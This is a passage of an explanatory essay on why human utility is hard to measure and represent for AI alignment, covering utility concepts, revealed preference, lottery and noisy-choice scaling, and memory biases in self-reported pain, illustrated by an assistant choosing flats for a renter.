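# Why Human Utility Is Hard to Observe, Estimate and Represent in a Computer

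## What is utility, and in what sense is it implicit and internal?

Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a person, or how good that person considers it. Economists use it to explain what people buy, moral philosophers use it to compare policies, and computer scientists use a closely related quantity, reward, to give a machine a goal. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, relies heavily on the idea. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found utility maximisation in 87 per cent of the 94 alignment papers they read. The usual plan is for a system to estimate a function that assigns numbers to outcomes according to what people want, and then to choose actions that lead to outcomes with high numbers. Much of the difficulty is in the estimation, because no instrument measures utility directly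 and few people could write down everything they want.

A small case makes the difficulty concrete. Maya is looking for a flat and has seen three.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Maya's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,200 | 20 minutes | first |
| C | 1,050 | 35 minutes | second |
| A | 900 | 50 minutes | third |

She now wants a software assistant to choose among new listings for her. One might say the assistant needs to know her utility for flats, but "utility" can mean at least four different quantities.

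### Four quantities under one name

The oldest sense of utility is felt pleasure. In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he treated as equivalent. Economists later used the term for the good that the object produces, which they long continued to think of as pleasure minus pain. In this sense, Maya's utility for flat A depends on how her fifty-minute commute feels each morning.

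During the twentieth century, economists stopped defining utility as pleasure and began defining it in terms of preference. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives two reasons for the change. Economists no longer had to depend on an outdated psychology, and they could observe people's choices instead of relying on introspection about happiness. On this view, Maya's utility for B is whatever number matches the place her choices give B among her options.

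*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes experienced utility from decision utility. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome feels while a person lives through it. Decision utility is the weight the outcome has in the person's choices. The paper illustrates the difference with an example credited to Paul Romer, in which a man with profound amnesia has two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, so that he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him even though their experienced utility is very different, and an economist who recorded only which toaster he used would not detect that difference.

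The example shows that choices reveal experienced utility only when people know what each option will feel like. Without that knowledge, economists can't justify ignoring experienced utility on the grounds that a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever brings the most of it. Amnesia removes the knowledge completely, and Kahneman and colleagues argue that ordinary errors in remembering past episodes do something similar to people with normal memories. The evidence that the shock hurts is the gasp, which is behaviour but not a choice.

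The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks that using "utility" in two senses has done damage. Economists use the word for a person's good when they judge policies, and for the value of a function that represents the person's preferences when they explain behaviour. In the second sense, people maximise their utility by definition. The man with the toasters does so whichever toaster he picks, even if his choice is bad for him. Economists easily slip from one sense to the other because they tend to assume that a thing is better for someone exactly when she prefers it. Broome advises against using the word for a person's good at all.

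Harsanyi accepted neither pleasure nor actual preference as the right account of utility. He argued against pleasure on the grounds that people want things outside their own heads, such as real success and real love, and would not settle for a perfect illusion of either. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do it mainly for the children's happiness. He also mentioned Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred pain to a clouded mind.

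Harsanyi uses the case of Ron, who has pneumonia, to argue against defining utility by actual preferences. One medicine is the best treatment and another would do almost nothing, but Ron believes the reverse and asks for the useless one. His informed preference is for the medicine that works. Harsanyi defines this as the preference Ron would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He proposes to define utility by informed preferences, at least in ethics and in the part of economics that judges policies.

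Maya could easily be in Ron's position if, say, flat B sits above a bar that was shut on the afternoon she visited. Her actual ranking puts B first, but she might rank it lower after one Saturday night there. An assistant meant to serve her should presumably use the ranking she would give after that night. Harsanyi concedes, though, that informed preferences are theoretical constructs nobody can observe directly, so an assistant would have the least evidence about the preferences it would be most attractive to target.

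A machine's reward is different from utility. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the term to research on animal behaviour. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a reward is a number that the system receives after each action. The designers decide what earns reward, and training pushes the system to accumulate as much of it as possible. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe reward as the designer's way of communicating what the system should achieve, and they warn against using it to prescribe how. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Reward need not be good for anybody, and it tracks Maya's utility, in any sense of the word, only as far as somebody has made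 it do so.

### Internal and implicit

Human utility is internal if it lies in a person's mind, where no one else can observe it directly. It is implicit if it guides the person's choices but the person cannot fully state it. Asking people about their utility helps with the first difficulty, and watching them choose helps with the second.

Pain during a medical examination is internal because only the patient feels it, but it is not implicit, because the patient can report how strong it is. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients at a Toronto hospital reported their level of discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that took 23 minutes on average.

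Kahneman and colleagues argue that a private event of this kind can be measured, which many economists would have denied. Psychologists have long measured the loudness of a noise and the felt temperature of a limb, which are just as private. These measurements are credible because reported intensity rises with the physical stimulus in an orderly way, often as a power function (intensity proportional to the stimulus raised to some fixed exponent), and the curve looks similar from one person to the next. The same is true of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. The similar curves make it hard to dismiss the ratings as random, though they don't prove that two patients who give the same rating feel the same amount of pain.

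A preference that is implicit without being internal is harder to find in pure form, but choosing a chair comes close. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer vision system that learned from videos of people deciding where to sit in offices and meeting rooms. The system uses the video to simulate each sitter's body in 14 parts and estimate the forces on it. From people's choices, it learned the range of force on each part of the body that they find comfortable. Hardly any sitter could state those ranges. The feeling of comfort is private, but an outsider can estimate the forces that guide the choice and, in that respect, knows more than the sitter.

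Zhu and colleagues argue that an observer can construct a rational agent's utility function from its preferences, even if the agent does not know the function. This depends heavily on the agent being rational and on the observer having the right list of motives. People choose a seat for comfort, but also because it is close or because of who is sitting next to it. A system that attributed every choice to comfort would be wrong about which forces on the body people find comfortable.

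Much of what Maya wants is probably both internal and implicit. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that most human values are implicit. Harsanyi describes people who pretend to have fashionable tastes for so long that they no longer know what they really prefer, so asking them produces a confident but wrong answer. Informed preferences are even harder to learn by asking. Someone has to work out Ron's preference for the right medicine from his desire to get well and medical facts he lacks. A better questionnaire wouldn't reveal this preference, because it isn't already in his mind.

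### From a ranking to a function

A utility function gives every option a number, in such a way that a preferred option always gets the higher one:

U(x) > U(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y.

For Maya this means U(B) > U(C) > U(A). Such a function does not exist for every set of preferences. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) lists completeness, transitivity and continuity among the conditions. Completeness means that Maya can compare any two flats. Transitivity means that if she prefers B to C and C to A, she also prefers B to A. Continuity means, roughly, that her preferences don't jump between nearly identical flats.

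The scores 3, 2 and 1 for B, C and A represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any transformation that keeps the order is allowed:

U′ = f(U), where f is any increasing function.

An interval scale, which economists call cardinal, carries more. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but ratios of differences have meaning:

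U′ = aU + b, with a greater than 0.

Suppose that moving from A to C matters twice as much to Maya as moving from C to B. We can represent this by scoring A, C and B as 0, 2 and 3, or as 10, 50 and 70. Calling B one and a half times as good as C would still make no sense, because that ratio holds only for the first set of scores.

The extra information matters as soon as chance comes in. Imagine that the assistant can secure a flat like C today, or hold out with an even chance of ending up with one like B and an even chance of one like A. If it goes by average score, then with 0, 2 and 3 for A, C and B it should take C, because holding out averages 1.5. With 0, 1 and 3 it should hold out, because 1.5 now beats 1. Both sets of scores fit Maya's ranking perfectly. (And if the scores measure how good each flat is for her, averaging them assumes that risk to her good is no bad thing in itself,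 which Broome finds implausible.)

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for describing a system that acts over time. Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office illustrates each one.

| Term | Meaning | Notation | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the situation the system is in | s | battery high or low |
| Action | something the system can do there | a | search, wait or recharge |
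| Policy | a rule that fixes what the system does in each state | π(s) = a | search when high, recharge when low |
| Reward function | a rule that gives a number to each action in each state | R(s, a) | +1 for a can, −3 for a flat battery |
| Return | the total reward over time | G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | total for a working day |

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it "represents the value of time", and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. If γ = 0.9, a robot that finds a can, finds another, and then runs its battery flat has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 3, or −0.53. One that finds a can, recharges, and finds another gets 1 + 0 + 0.81, or 1.81. Recharging is the better move even though it earns no immediate reward. So the closest thing to the utility of an outcome is the return on a whole course of action, and a single reward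 is only one part of that return.

### Why designers want such a function

A system that plans in new situations needs some way to rank outcomes that nobody has ranked for it. If an assistant only ever encountered flats that Maya had already judged, it could use a list of her verdicts. But that list doesn't cover the next listing, which costs 1,350 and is ten minutes from her office. A function defined on the features of a flat gives a score to any flat, including this one.

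The obvious alternative, copying what Maya does, fails easily when circumstances change. Suppose the assistant has learned to skip every listing in flat A's part of town, and then a new rail line cuts the commute from there to 15 minutes. The copied policy would still skip those listings, while a function that scores rent and commute would rank them correctly without further help from Maya. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" for this sort of reason. If the function is wrong, however, its errors also carry over to new situations.

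Maya could also approve each decision herself. This works for flats, as long as listings stay up for more than a few minutes. Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people may be unable to immediately and continuously direct powerful systems that run faster than people can think, and that such systems would need some grasp of people's preferences beforehand.

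None of this requires Maya to have a utility function in her head. Zhu and colleagues stress that a function can describe someone's preferences without that person ever consulting it. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the claim that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised a utility function from the claim that such functions are a useful model of human preferences. A utility function would be useful to the designer, which is a reason to look for one but not evidence that Maya's preferences will fit it.

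Even a utility function that fits Maya's ranking well would be incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) points out that a utility function represents only that some option is preferable, not why. Suppose another new listing has the same rent as B, 1,200, and the same 20-minute commute, but is in a basement. The assistant has data on the rent and commute of the three flats Maya ranked but not on their daylight, so any function it fits to her ranking will give the basement flat the same score as B.

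## How much does a choice reveal about utility?

Maya told the assistant how she ranks the three flats, but it could also have inferred the ranking by watching which flats she picked. Economists have preferred to learn about utility from choices for most of a century. Choices reveal decision utility rather than experienced utility. Even if Maya always chooses consistently, her choices between flats reveal only the order of her utilities. Choices between gambles, or records of how often she picks each flat, reveal more, but only with extra assumptions.

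### From the hedonimeter to revealed preference

The economists who put utility at the centre of their subject in the 1870s wanted it to do more than rank options. *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* (Moscati, 2011) shows that William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras took measuring to mean finding the ratio of a thing to a unit. A table is two metres long, for example, because it is twice as long as a metre rod. Measuring Maya's pleasure in flat B would then take a standard unit of pleasure, and nobody had one. Jevons and Walras both had to explain how a quantity they couldn't measure could matter so much to their theories. Jevons also doubted that anyone could compare the feelings of two different minds. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record the height of a person's pleasure, but nobody built one.

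Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt that economists could measure pleasure scientifically, and he showed that they could explain what people buy without it. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt the theory of demand around the rate at which a person would give up one good for another. Maya's picks put a limit on her own rate. Flat B costs 150 a month more than C and has a commute 15 minutes shorter. If rent and commute are all she cares about, picking B shows that those 15 minutes are worth at least 150 a month to her, or 10 a month per minute. For a utility function U, with commute t and rent r, the exact rate is

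rate = (∂U/∂t) / (∂U/∂r).

If an economist replaces U with f(U), where f is any increasing function, the top and bottom of the fraction both gain the factor f′(U), which cancels. The rate therefore depends only on how Maya ranks possible flats, so Hicks and Allen could use it without deciding how much pleasure any flat gives her.

In 1938, Paul Samuelson tried to start from the purchases themselves. If Maya takes B when she could have had C, she has revealed a preference for B over C, whatever she was thinking. For this to work, her choices have to be consistent: if she ever picks B when C is available, she must never pick C when B is available. This condition is called the weak axiom of revealed preference. With more than two options, the observer also has to rule out cycles, such as picking B over C, C over A, and A over B. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite record of purchases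 without such cycles fits some utility function, and gave inequalities from which an economist can compute one.

If Maya's riskless choices fit one utility function, they also fit every increasing transformation of it, so an assistant could not tell these functions apart however long it watched her. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, under stated assumptions. Riskless choices can identify the order of Maya's utilities but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Even identifying the order requires seeing her choose from the right sets of options. If flats A, B and C are all available and she takes B, the assistant learns nothing about how she ranks A against C. To learn that, it would have to see her choose when B is unavailable.

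### What choices between lotteries add

Herfeld, in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account*, reviews a later book by Moscati on the history of utility measurement. She recounts that Samuelson brought the modern definition of cardinal utility, as an interval scale, into economics when the ordinal approach dominated the study of demand. The idea became useful in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied choices under risk. They gave axioms for Daniel Bernoulli's old principle that people should judge a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

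Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and it needs four axioms. Completeness and transitivity carry over from the ranking of flats, but now apply to Maya's ranking of lotteries. Continuity means that if she ranks B above C and C above A, some lottery between A and B is exactly as good to her as getting C for certain. Independence means that mixing the same thing into two lotteries doesn't reverse her preference between them. For example, if she prefers B to C, she should prefer "B on heads, A on tails" to "C on heads, A on tails", because the two gambles differ only when the coin lands heads.

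If Maya's preferences satisfy all four, the theorem guarantees a function u such that she prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … > q₁u(x₁) + q₂u(x₂) + …,

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes in L and the q's are their probabilities in M. The function is almost unique. Any other function that represents her preferences by averages in this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0, so u is on an interval scale.

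The theorem also suggests a way to measure u. The zero and the unit are free, so let u(B) = 1 and u(A) = 0. The assistant then offers Maya a choice between C for certain and a lottery that gives B with probability p and A otherwise, and adjusts p until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens at p = 0.7. Then

u(C) = 0.7 × u(B) + 0.3 × u(A) = 0.7.

Independence lets the assistant use this number to predict Maya's other choices. The assistant can replace C in any lottery with the 0.7 chance of B that she finds equally good. An even chance of C or A is then worth the same to her as a 0.35 chance of B, with A otherwise. So the assistant can predict that she would prefer a 0.4 chance of B, with A otherwise, to an even chance of C or A. It has never seen her make this choice, but it can offer her the choice to check the prediction.

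The step in utility from A to C is 7/3 as large as the step from C to B, whatever zero and unit the assistant picks. With this ratio, the assistant can decide whether to secure a flat like C or hold out for an even chance of one like A or one like B, a decision that couldn't be made from the ranking alone. Holding out has an average utility of 0.5, which is less than C's 0.7, so the assistant should take C.

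Maya's answer of 0.7 combines what she thinks of the flats with what she thinks of risk, and no lottery question separates the two. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion that C is 70 per cent of the way from A to B in how good it is for her. She may think C is only halfway, but hate not knowing where she will live, and so demand a high chance of B before she will gamble. According to Herfeld, economists argued for years about what these numbers mean before many settled on a modest view, in which assigning the numbers is partly a convention and they only have to predict what people choose. On that view, 0.7 summarises how Maya deals with lotteries, provided she obeys the axioms, though later experiments found that many people don't.

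### What noise adds

So far Maya has made the same choice every time she faced the same options. Real people vary, and the noisy-choice model turns that variation into a source of evidence. It assumes that better options are chosen more often, in proportion to the exponential of their scaled utility. For two flats x and y,

P(x) = exp(u(x)/σ) / [exp(u(x)/σ) + exp(u(y)/σ)].

The number σ is the amount of noise. When it is close to zero, Maya nearly always takes the better flat, and when it is very large, she is almost equally likely to take either one. If there are more than two flats, each one adds a term to the bottom of the fraction.

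The noise can be explained in several ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the economists' version, in which each option's utility gets a random addition that the person knows about and the observer doesn't. The person always takes the option with the highest total. If the additions follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the formula above exactly. Many machine learning researchers reach the same formula by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Rawat and Rust find it hard to see why a person would care about that, though they mention that Matejka and McKay derive the formula by assuming that gathering information takes effort.

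Both interpretations use the same formula, so choice frequencies can't show which is right, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help Maya. Suppose she picks C over B one day. In the economists' interpretation, C was the better choice for her that day, for some reason the assistant couldn't see. If the noise is error, she made a mistake, and a good assistant might ask whether she's sure.

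Dividing P(x) by P(y) and taking the natural logarithm gives

ln [P(x)/P(y)] = [u(x) − u(y)] / σ.

The assistant can observe everything on the left side of the equation by counting. The right side gives it only a difference in utility divided by σ. *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility* (Batley, 2007) describes two changes that leave the choice probabilities the same. One is adding the same constant to every utility, because the constant cancels. The other is multiplying every utility and the noise by the same positive factor.

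Suppose the assistant finds that Maya picks B over C 73 per cent of the time, and C over A 73 per cent of the time. The odds in each case are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is almost exactly 1, so each gap in utility is one σ. With A at 0 and σ as the unit, C is at 1 and B is at 2. Rescaling so that B is at 1, as in the lottery method, puts C at 0.5.

This scale also predicts that Maya will pick B over A about 88 per cent of the time, because B is two units above A. But it can't separate how much someone cares about a difference from how consistently they choose. Suppose a colleague of Maya's picks B over C 95 per cent of the time, which makes the colleague's gap 2.9 units. The colleague might care about three times as much as Maya about the difference between the flats, or might care exactly as much and choose with about a third of the noise. Any mixture of the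 two explanations fits just as well, and watching both of them choose flats for longer wouldn't show which is right.

Choices between flats are supposed to fix only an order, but counting them can give an interval scale because we add an assumption about noise. In Batley's example, a person chooses from the same three options five times. The person's ranking varies, so one option wins three times, another wins twice, and the last never wins. Squaring all the utilities changes the gaps between them but leaves every choice the same. We therefore can't infer the sizes of the gaps from the frequencies unless we assume that the noise has a certain shape and doesn't depend on the pair of options.

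The assumed shape of the noise makes some difference, though often not a large one. If Maya had picked B over C 73 per cent of the time and C over A 95 per cent, the second utility gap would be 3.0 times the first under the noisy-choice model and 2.7 times under normally distributed noise. Those two percentages alone are not enough to tell which ratio is right.

The method estimates the sizes of the gaps in utility entirely from inconsistent choices, so it works worst on the people who choose most reliably. If Maya picked B over C every time, the logarithm would be infinite, and the assistant would again know only that she prefers B.

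Another problem is practical, since nobody rents the same flat a hundred times. Batley describes how the economist Daniel McFadden made the approach usable by applying it to the choices of a population instead of the repeated choices of one person. That suited economists, who mostly study markets. But if 73 out of 100 renters choose B over C, all 100 may waver as Maya does, or 73 may always choose B and 27 always choose C. In the second case, the one-unit gap describes how tastes vary across the city rather than any one renter's utilities.

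### Why the two scales need not agree

Maya's flat C is at 0.7 on one scale and 0.5 on the other. The choice of zero and unit can't explain the difference, because A is at 0 and B is at 1 on both scales.

| | Lottery method | Noisy-choice model |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant observes | the chance of B that Maya finds as good as C | how often she picks each flat |
| Main assumption | the four axioms | noise of one shape and size for every pair |
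| Position of C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Step from A to C, compared with C to B | 7/3 as large | the same size |

If a single utility function lay behind both sets of answers, with C at 0.7 and the same noise for every pair, the step from A to C would be 7/3 as large as the step from C to B. Maya picks B over C 73 per cent of the time, so she should then pick C over A about 91 per cent of the time. She does so only 73 per cent of the time, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong for her.

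Maya's attitude to risk may be one reason the two numbers differ. If she dislikes gambling, that dislike raises her answer to the lottery question but doesn't affect how often she picks one definite flat over another. In that case, 0.5 may be closer to how good she thinks C is, and 0.7 is closer to how she wants someone to gamble on her behalf.

The noise could also vary from pair to pair, because some options are easier to compare than others. Suppose another flat in the same building is identical to B but costs 5 a month less. Maya would pick it over B at least 99 per cent of the time, because the two differ only in rent. The noisy-choice formula would then put the cheaper flat at least 4.6 units above B, more than twice the distance from A to B. It would also imply that she picks the cheaper flat over C at least 99.6 per cent of the time, but she would probably pick it about as often as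 she picks B over C, perhaps 74 per cent of the time.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a class of models that can cope with the twin. The probability of picking x over y depends on the gap in utility divided by a distance between the options:

P(x over y) = F( [u(x) − u(y)] / d(x, y) ),

where F is an increasing function and d is small for options that are easy to compare. A tiny gap divided by a tiny distance can be large, so Maya can pick the twin over B almost every time without liking it much more. He and Natenzon prove that these models have exactly one testable implication, which they call moderate transitivity. Suppose Maya picks x over y, and y over z, at least half the time. Then she must pick x over z more often than the lower of those two frequencies, unless all three are equal. The example passes, since 74 is higher than 73. The noisy-choice model has a stricter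 implication, that the frequency for x over z is at least the higher of the two, and 74 is a long way below 99.

The extra flexibility makes the sizes of the utility gaps uncertain to the assistant again. With a separate distance for every pair, a frequency of 73 per cent could come from a large gap between flats that are hard to compare or a small gap between flats that are easy to compare.

The scale the assistant uses can change its decision. Suppose it can secure Maya a flat like C or hold out for a 0.6 chance of one like B, with one like A otherwise. It should hold out according to the frequencies, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but take C according to her lottery answer, because 0.6 is less than the 0.7 chance she asked for. An assistant that learned her utilities by counting her choices, and then used them to calculate expected utility, would take this risk against her stated preference.

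Batley accepts cardinal numbers as a working device, as long as the conclusions drawn from them depend only on how they rank the options. In Batley's view, economists sometimes break that rule when they use the numbers to calculate how much consumers gain from a change. Averaging the numbers over the possible outcomes of a risk also relies on more than the ranking. That might still be reasonable, but someone should first check the result against a few of Maya's choices between lotteries.

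### What choices leave out

A choice is evidence only about the options the person had. With the noisy-choice model, the assistant can place B relative to A without seeing Maya choose between them, because she has chosen between each of them and C. She has made no choice that links any of the three to a houseboat. The assistant could score the houseboat by fitting a function of rent and commute, but that score would come from someone's decision that those were the features that mattered.

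Economists deliberately use past choices to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed, sometimes with good reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so Danes' past choices don't directly show what they would buy if the tax were low. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This result depends both on past choices and on the assumption that buyers' preferences would stay the same in a market nobody had yet observed.

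A different error arises when a person doesn't notice an option. Suppose Maya prefers a fourth flat, D, to B and would always take it if she saw it, but its listing has no photograph and she scrolls past it 80 per cent of the time. The assistant's records show that both flats were available and that she took D only 20 per cent of the time, so the noisy-choice model would put D 1.4 units below B. Her choices among the flats she has seen are consistent, but the assistant wrongly assumes that she was choosing between both flats every time. More data would only make it more confident in its estimate, because she really does take D 20 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent.

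False beliefs are harder to deal with because they can make one preference look like another. Suppose again that flat B is above a bar, which is closed but has an even chance of reopening. A quiet B is worth 1 to Maya, a noisy B is worth 0.2, and C is worth 0.7. She doesn't know about the bar, so she expects B to be quiet and picks it. The assistant knows about the bar and assumes that she does too. On that assumption, B is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × n to her, where n is the value of a noisy B, and she would pick it only if that came to at least 0.7. The assistant therefore concludes that n is at least 0.4, when it is actually 0.2, and greatly underestimates how much noise bothers her. If she had known about the bar, she would have valued B at 0.6 and picked C.

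The assistant makes the standard assumption that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption, but without it or something like it, we can't use people's behaviour to separate what they want from what they believe. They count the unknowns for a person who acts repeatedly over time, with ten possible situations and three actions in each. Complete knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies 20 numbers, but the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor contain 321 unknowns.

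Sometimes researchers can instead assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Anderson and colleagues of where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs could take, they could then work out from the serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances. It is safe enough to assume that professional tennis players want to win, but the assistant can't make a similar assumption about Maya and her flat, because it is trying to find out what she wants. It could, however, ask her whether she knows about the bar.

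## Can people report their own utility?

Besides asking Maya whether she knows about the bar, the assistant can ask how much she would mind living above one. Questions take very little effort and can cover flats she has never had to choose between. But her answer is useful only if she knows how she feels or will feel, and the assistant can tell what her words or numbers mean.

### The case for asking

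Maya's report of her own utility depends on when somebody asks her. *Back to Bentham?* uses "instant utility" for how good or bad a single moment feels, reported as it happens. Remembered utility is a person's later judgement of a whole episode, and predicted utility is how they expect an outcome to feel. Maya has never lived in flat B, so when she says she would enjoy living there, she is reporting predicted utility, probably based on what she remembers of other flats.

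Instant utility is the kind of utility most likely to be measurable. Kahneman and colleagues compare this kind of feeling to loudness, and it also seems to have a natural zero. If someone puts their hands in two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. Kahneman and colleagues think that "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is just as easy to recognise, so people can use it as a common reference point for ratings from different occasions.

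Observers' ratings also support asking people about their own experiences. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients in Toronto, an observer estimated the discomfort every 60 seconds in place of the patient. The average of the observer's highest and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with how bad the patients later said the procedure had been. The doctors' overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own. Random ratings wouldn't correlate this strongly. But a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the patients' ratings unexplained, and doctors and patients can agree while both are wrong. Both, for example, gave almost no weight to how long the procedure had lasted.

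### What memory does to a report

Someone who added up a painful episode properly would presumably count every minute of it. Kahneman and colleagues make this precise with three assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its total utility, improving a moment never lowers the total, and replacing part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. They prove that these assumptions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

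total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases, is zero at the neutral point, and says how much each rating counts. The ratings only have to be in the right order around a fixed zero, but then somebody has to find v. Ten minutes of pain rated 2 are worse than two minutes rated 8 if an 8 is four times as bad as a 2, and better if it is six times as bad.

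People don't seem to do this sum when they look back. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a study in which participants read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. The participants judged an episode rated 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than one rated 2, 5, 8, although the first contains everything in the second plus five more minutes of discomfort. Their judgements fit the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. That average is 8 for the shorter episode and 6 for the longer one. The weak influence of an episode's length on such judgements is called duration neglect.

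The same pattern appears when people judge their own feelings. In an experiment reviewed by Kahneman and colleagues, participants watched 16 short plotless films, half of them pleasant (such as a coral reef) and half unpleasant (such as an amputation). Each film had a version lasting about 45 seconds and another lasting about two minutes. Participants moved a knob to record their feelings while watching, then rated each film as a whole. The peak-end average correlated 0.77 with the overall ratings for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. After controlling for this average, the researchers found that a film's length made almost no difference to its rating. Among the colonoscopy patients, the overall rating correlated 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with duration, even though procedures ranged from 4 minutes to more than an hour.

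The cold-water experiment tested whether these memories affect choices. Thirty-two students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed it to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the longer trial first. When they had to choose one trial to do again, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. So did 24 of 37 in a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings.

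The longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more, so it is worse whatever v is. Of the 21 students who felt the water become distinctly less painful, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but they hardly used that knowledge when choosing. Kahneman and colleagues also report that people comparing written descriptions of a long and a short episode side by side almost always pick the one with less pain.

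The effect on memory also appeared in a hospital trial, but the effect on behaviour was less certain. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal procedure or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end. The final minutes hurt less in the second group (1.7 on a ten-point scale, against 2.5), and those patients remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). Over the next five years or so, 53 per cent of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, their reasons for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

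The trial also raises doubt about the peak-end rule itself. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with the final pain. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, but the plain average did about as well. Duration had essentially no effect. Like the peak-end rule, a plain average doesn't depend on duration and implies that a milder ending improves the memory. Pain ratings of 2, 5 and 8 average 5, for example, and adding a final 4 lowers the average to 4.75. So the evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that people give special weight to the peak and the end.

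Neither finding can safely be applied to everything people remember. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarises research in which the peak-end pattern weakened between three and seven weeks after the event. In three national samples, the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they rated a whole day. Back and co-authors (2025) found that peak and end effects in reports of well-being depended on whether the question was general or specific. Maya's memory of one terrible train journey last week may therefore be a poor guide to that journey, while her memory of a year's commuting may be closer to the typical morning.

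The assistant could avoid some of these errors by prompting her to record how she feels during the commute, or by asking separately how long it lasted and how bad it was on average, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest. It can't do either for a flat she hasn't lived in. And if her memories of past flats are distorted, her predictions about new ones probably will be too.

There is also some dispute about what counts as a distortion. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues call the choice of the longer cold-water trial a mistake, and it is hard to see what the students gained from the extra 30 seconds. The longer colonoscopy is harder to judge, because a patient who remembers less pain may spend less time dreading the next examination, and that dread is an experience too. She may also be more willing to come back for a test that could find cancer. *Back to Bentham?* allows for pleasures that continue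 after the event, such as showing people pictures of a safari, and limits its analysis to cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility the relevant standard. A pain record that ends when the doctor removes the instrument omits any later effects, so it can't settle whether the longer procedure was worse for the patient.

### Whether people know why they choose

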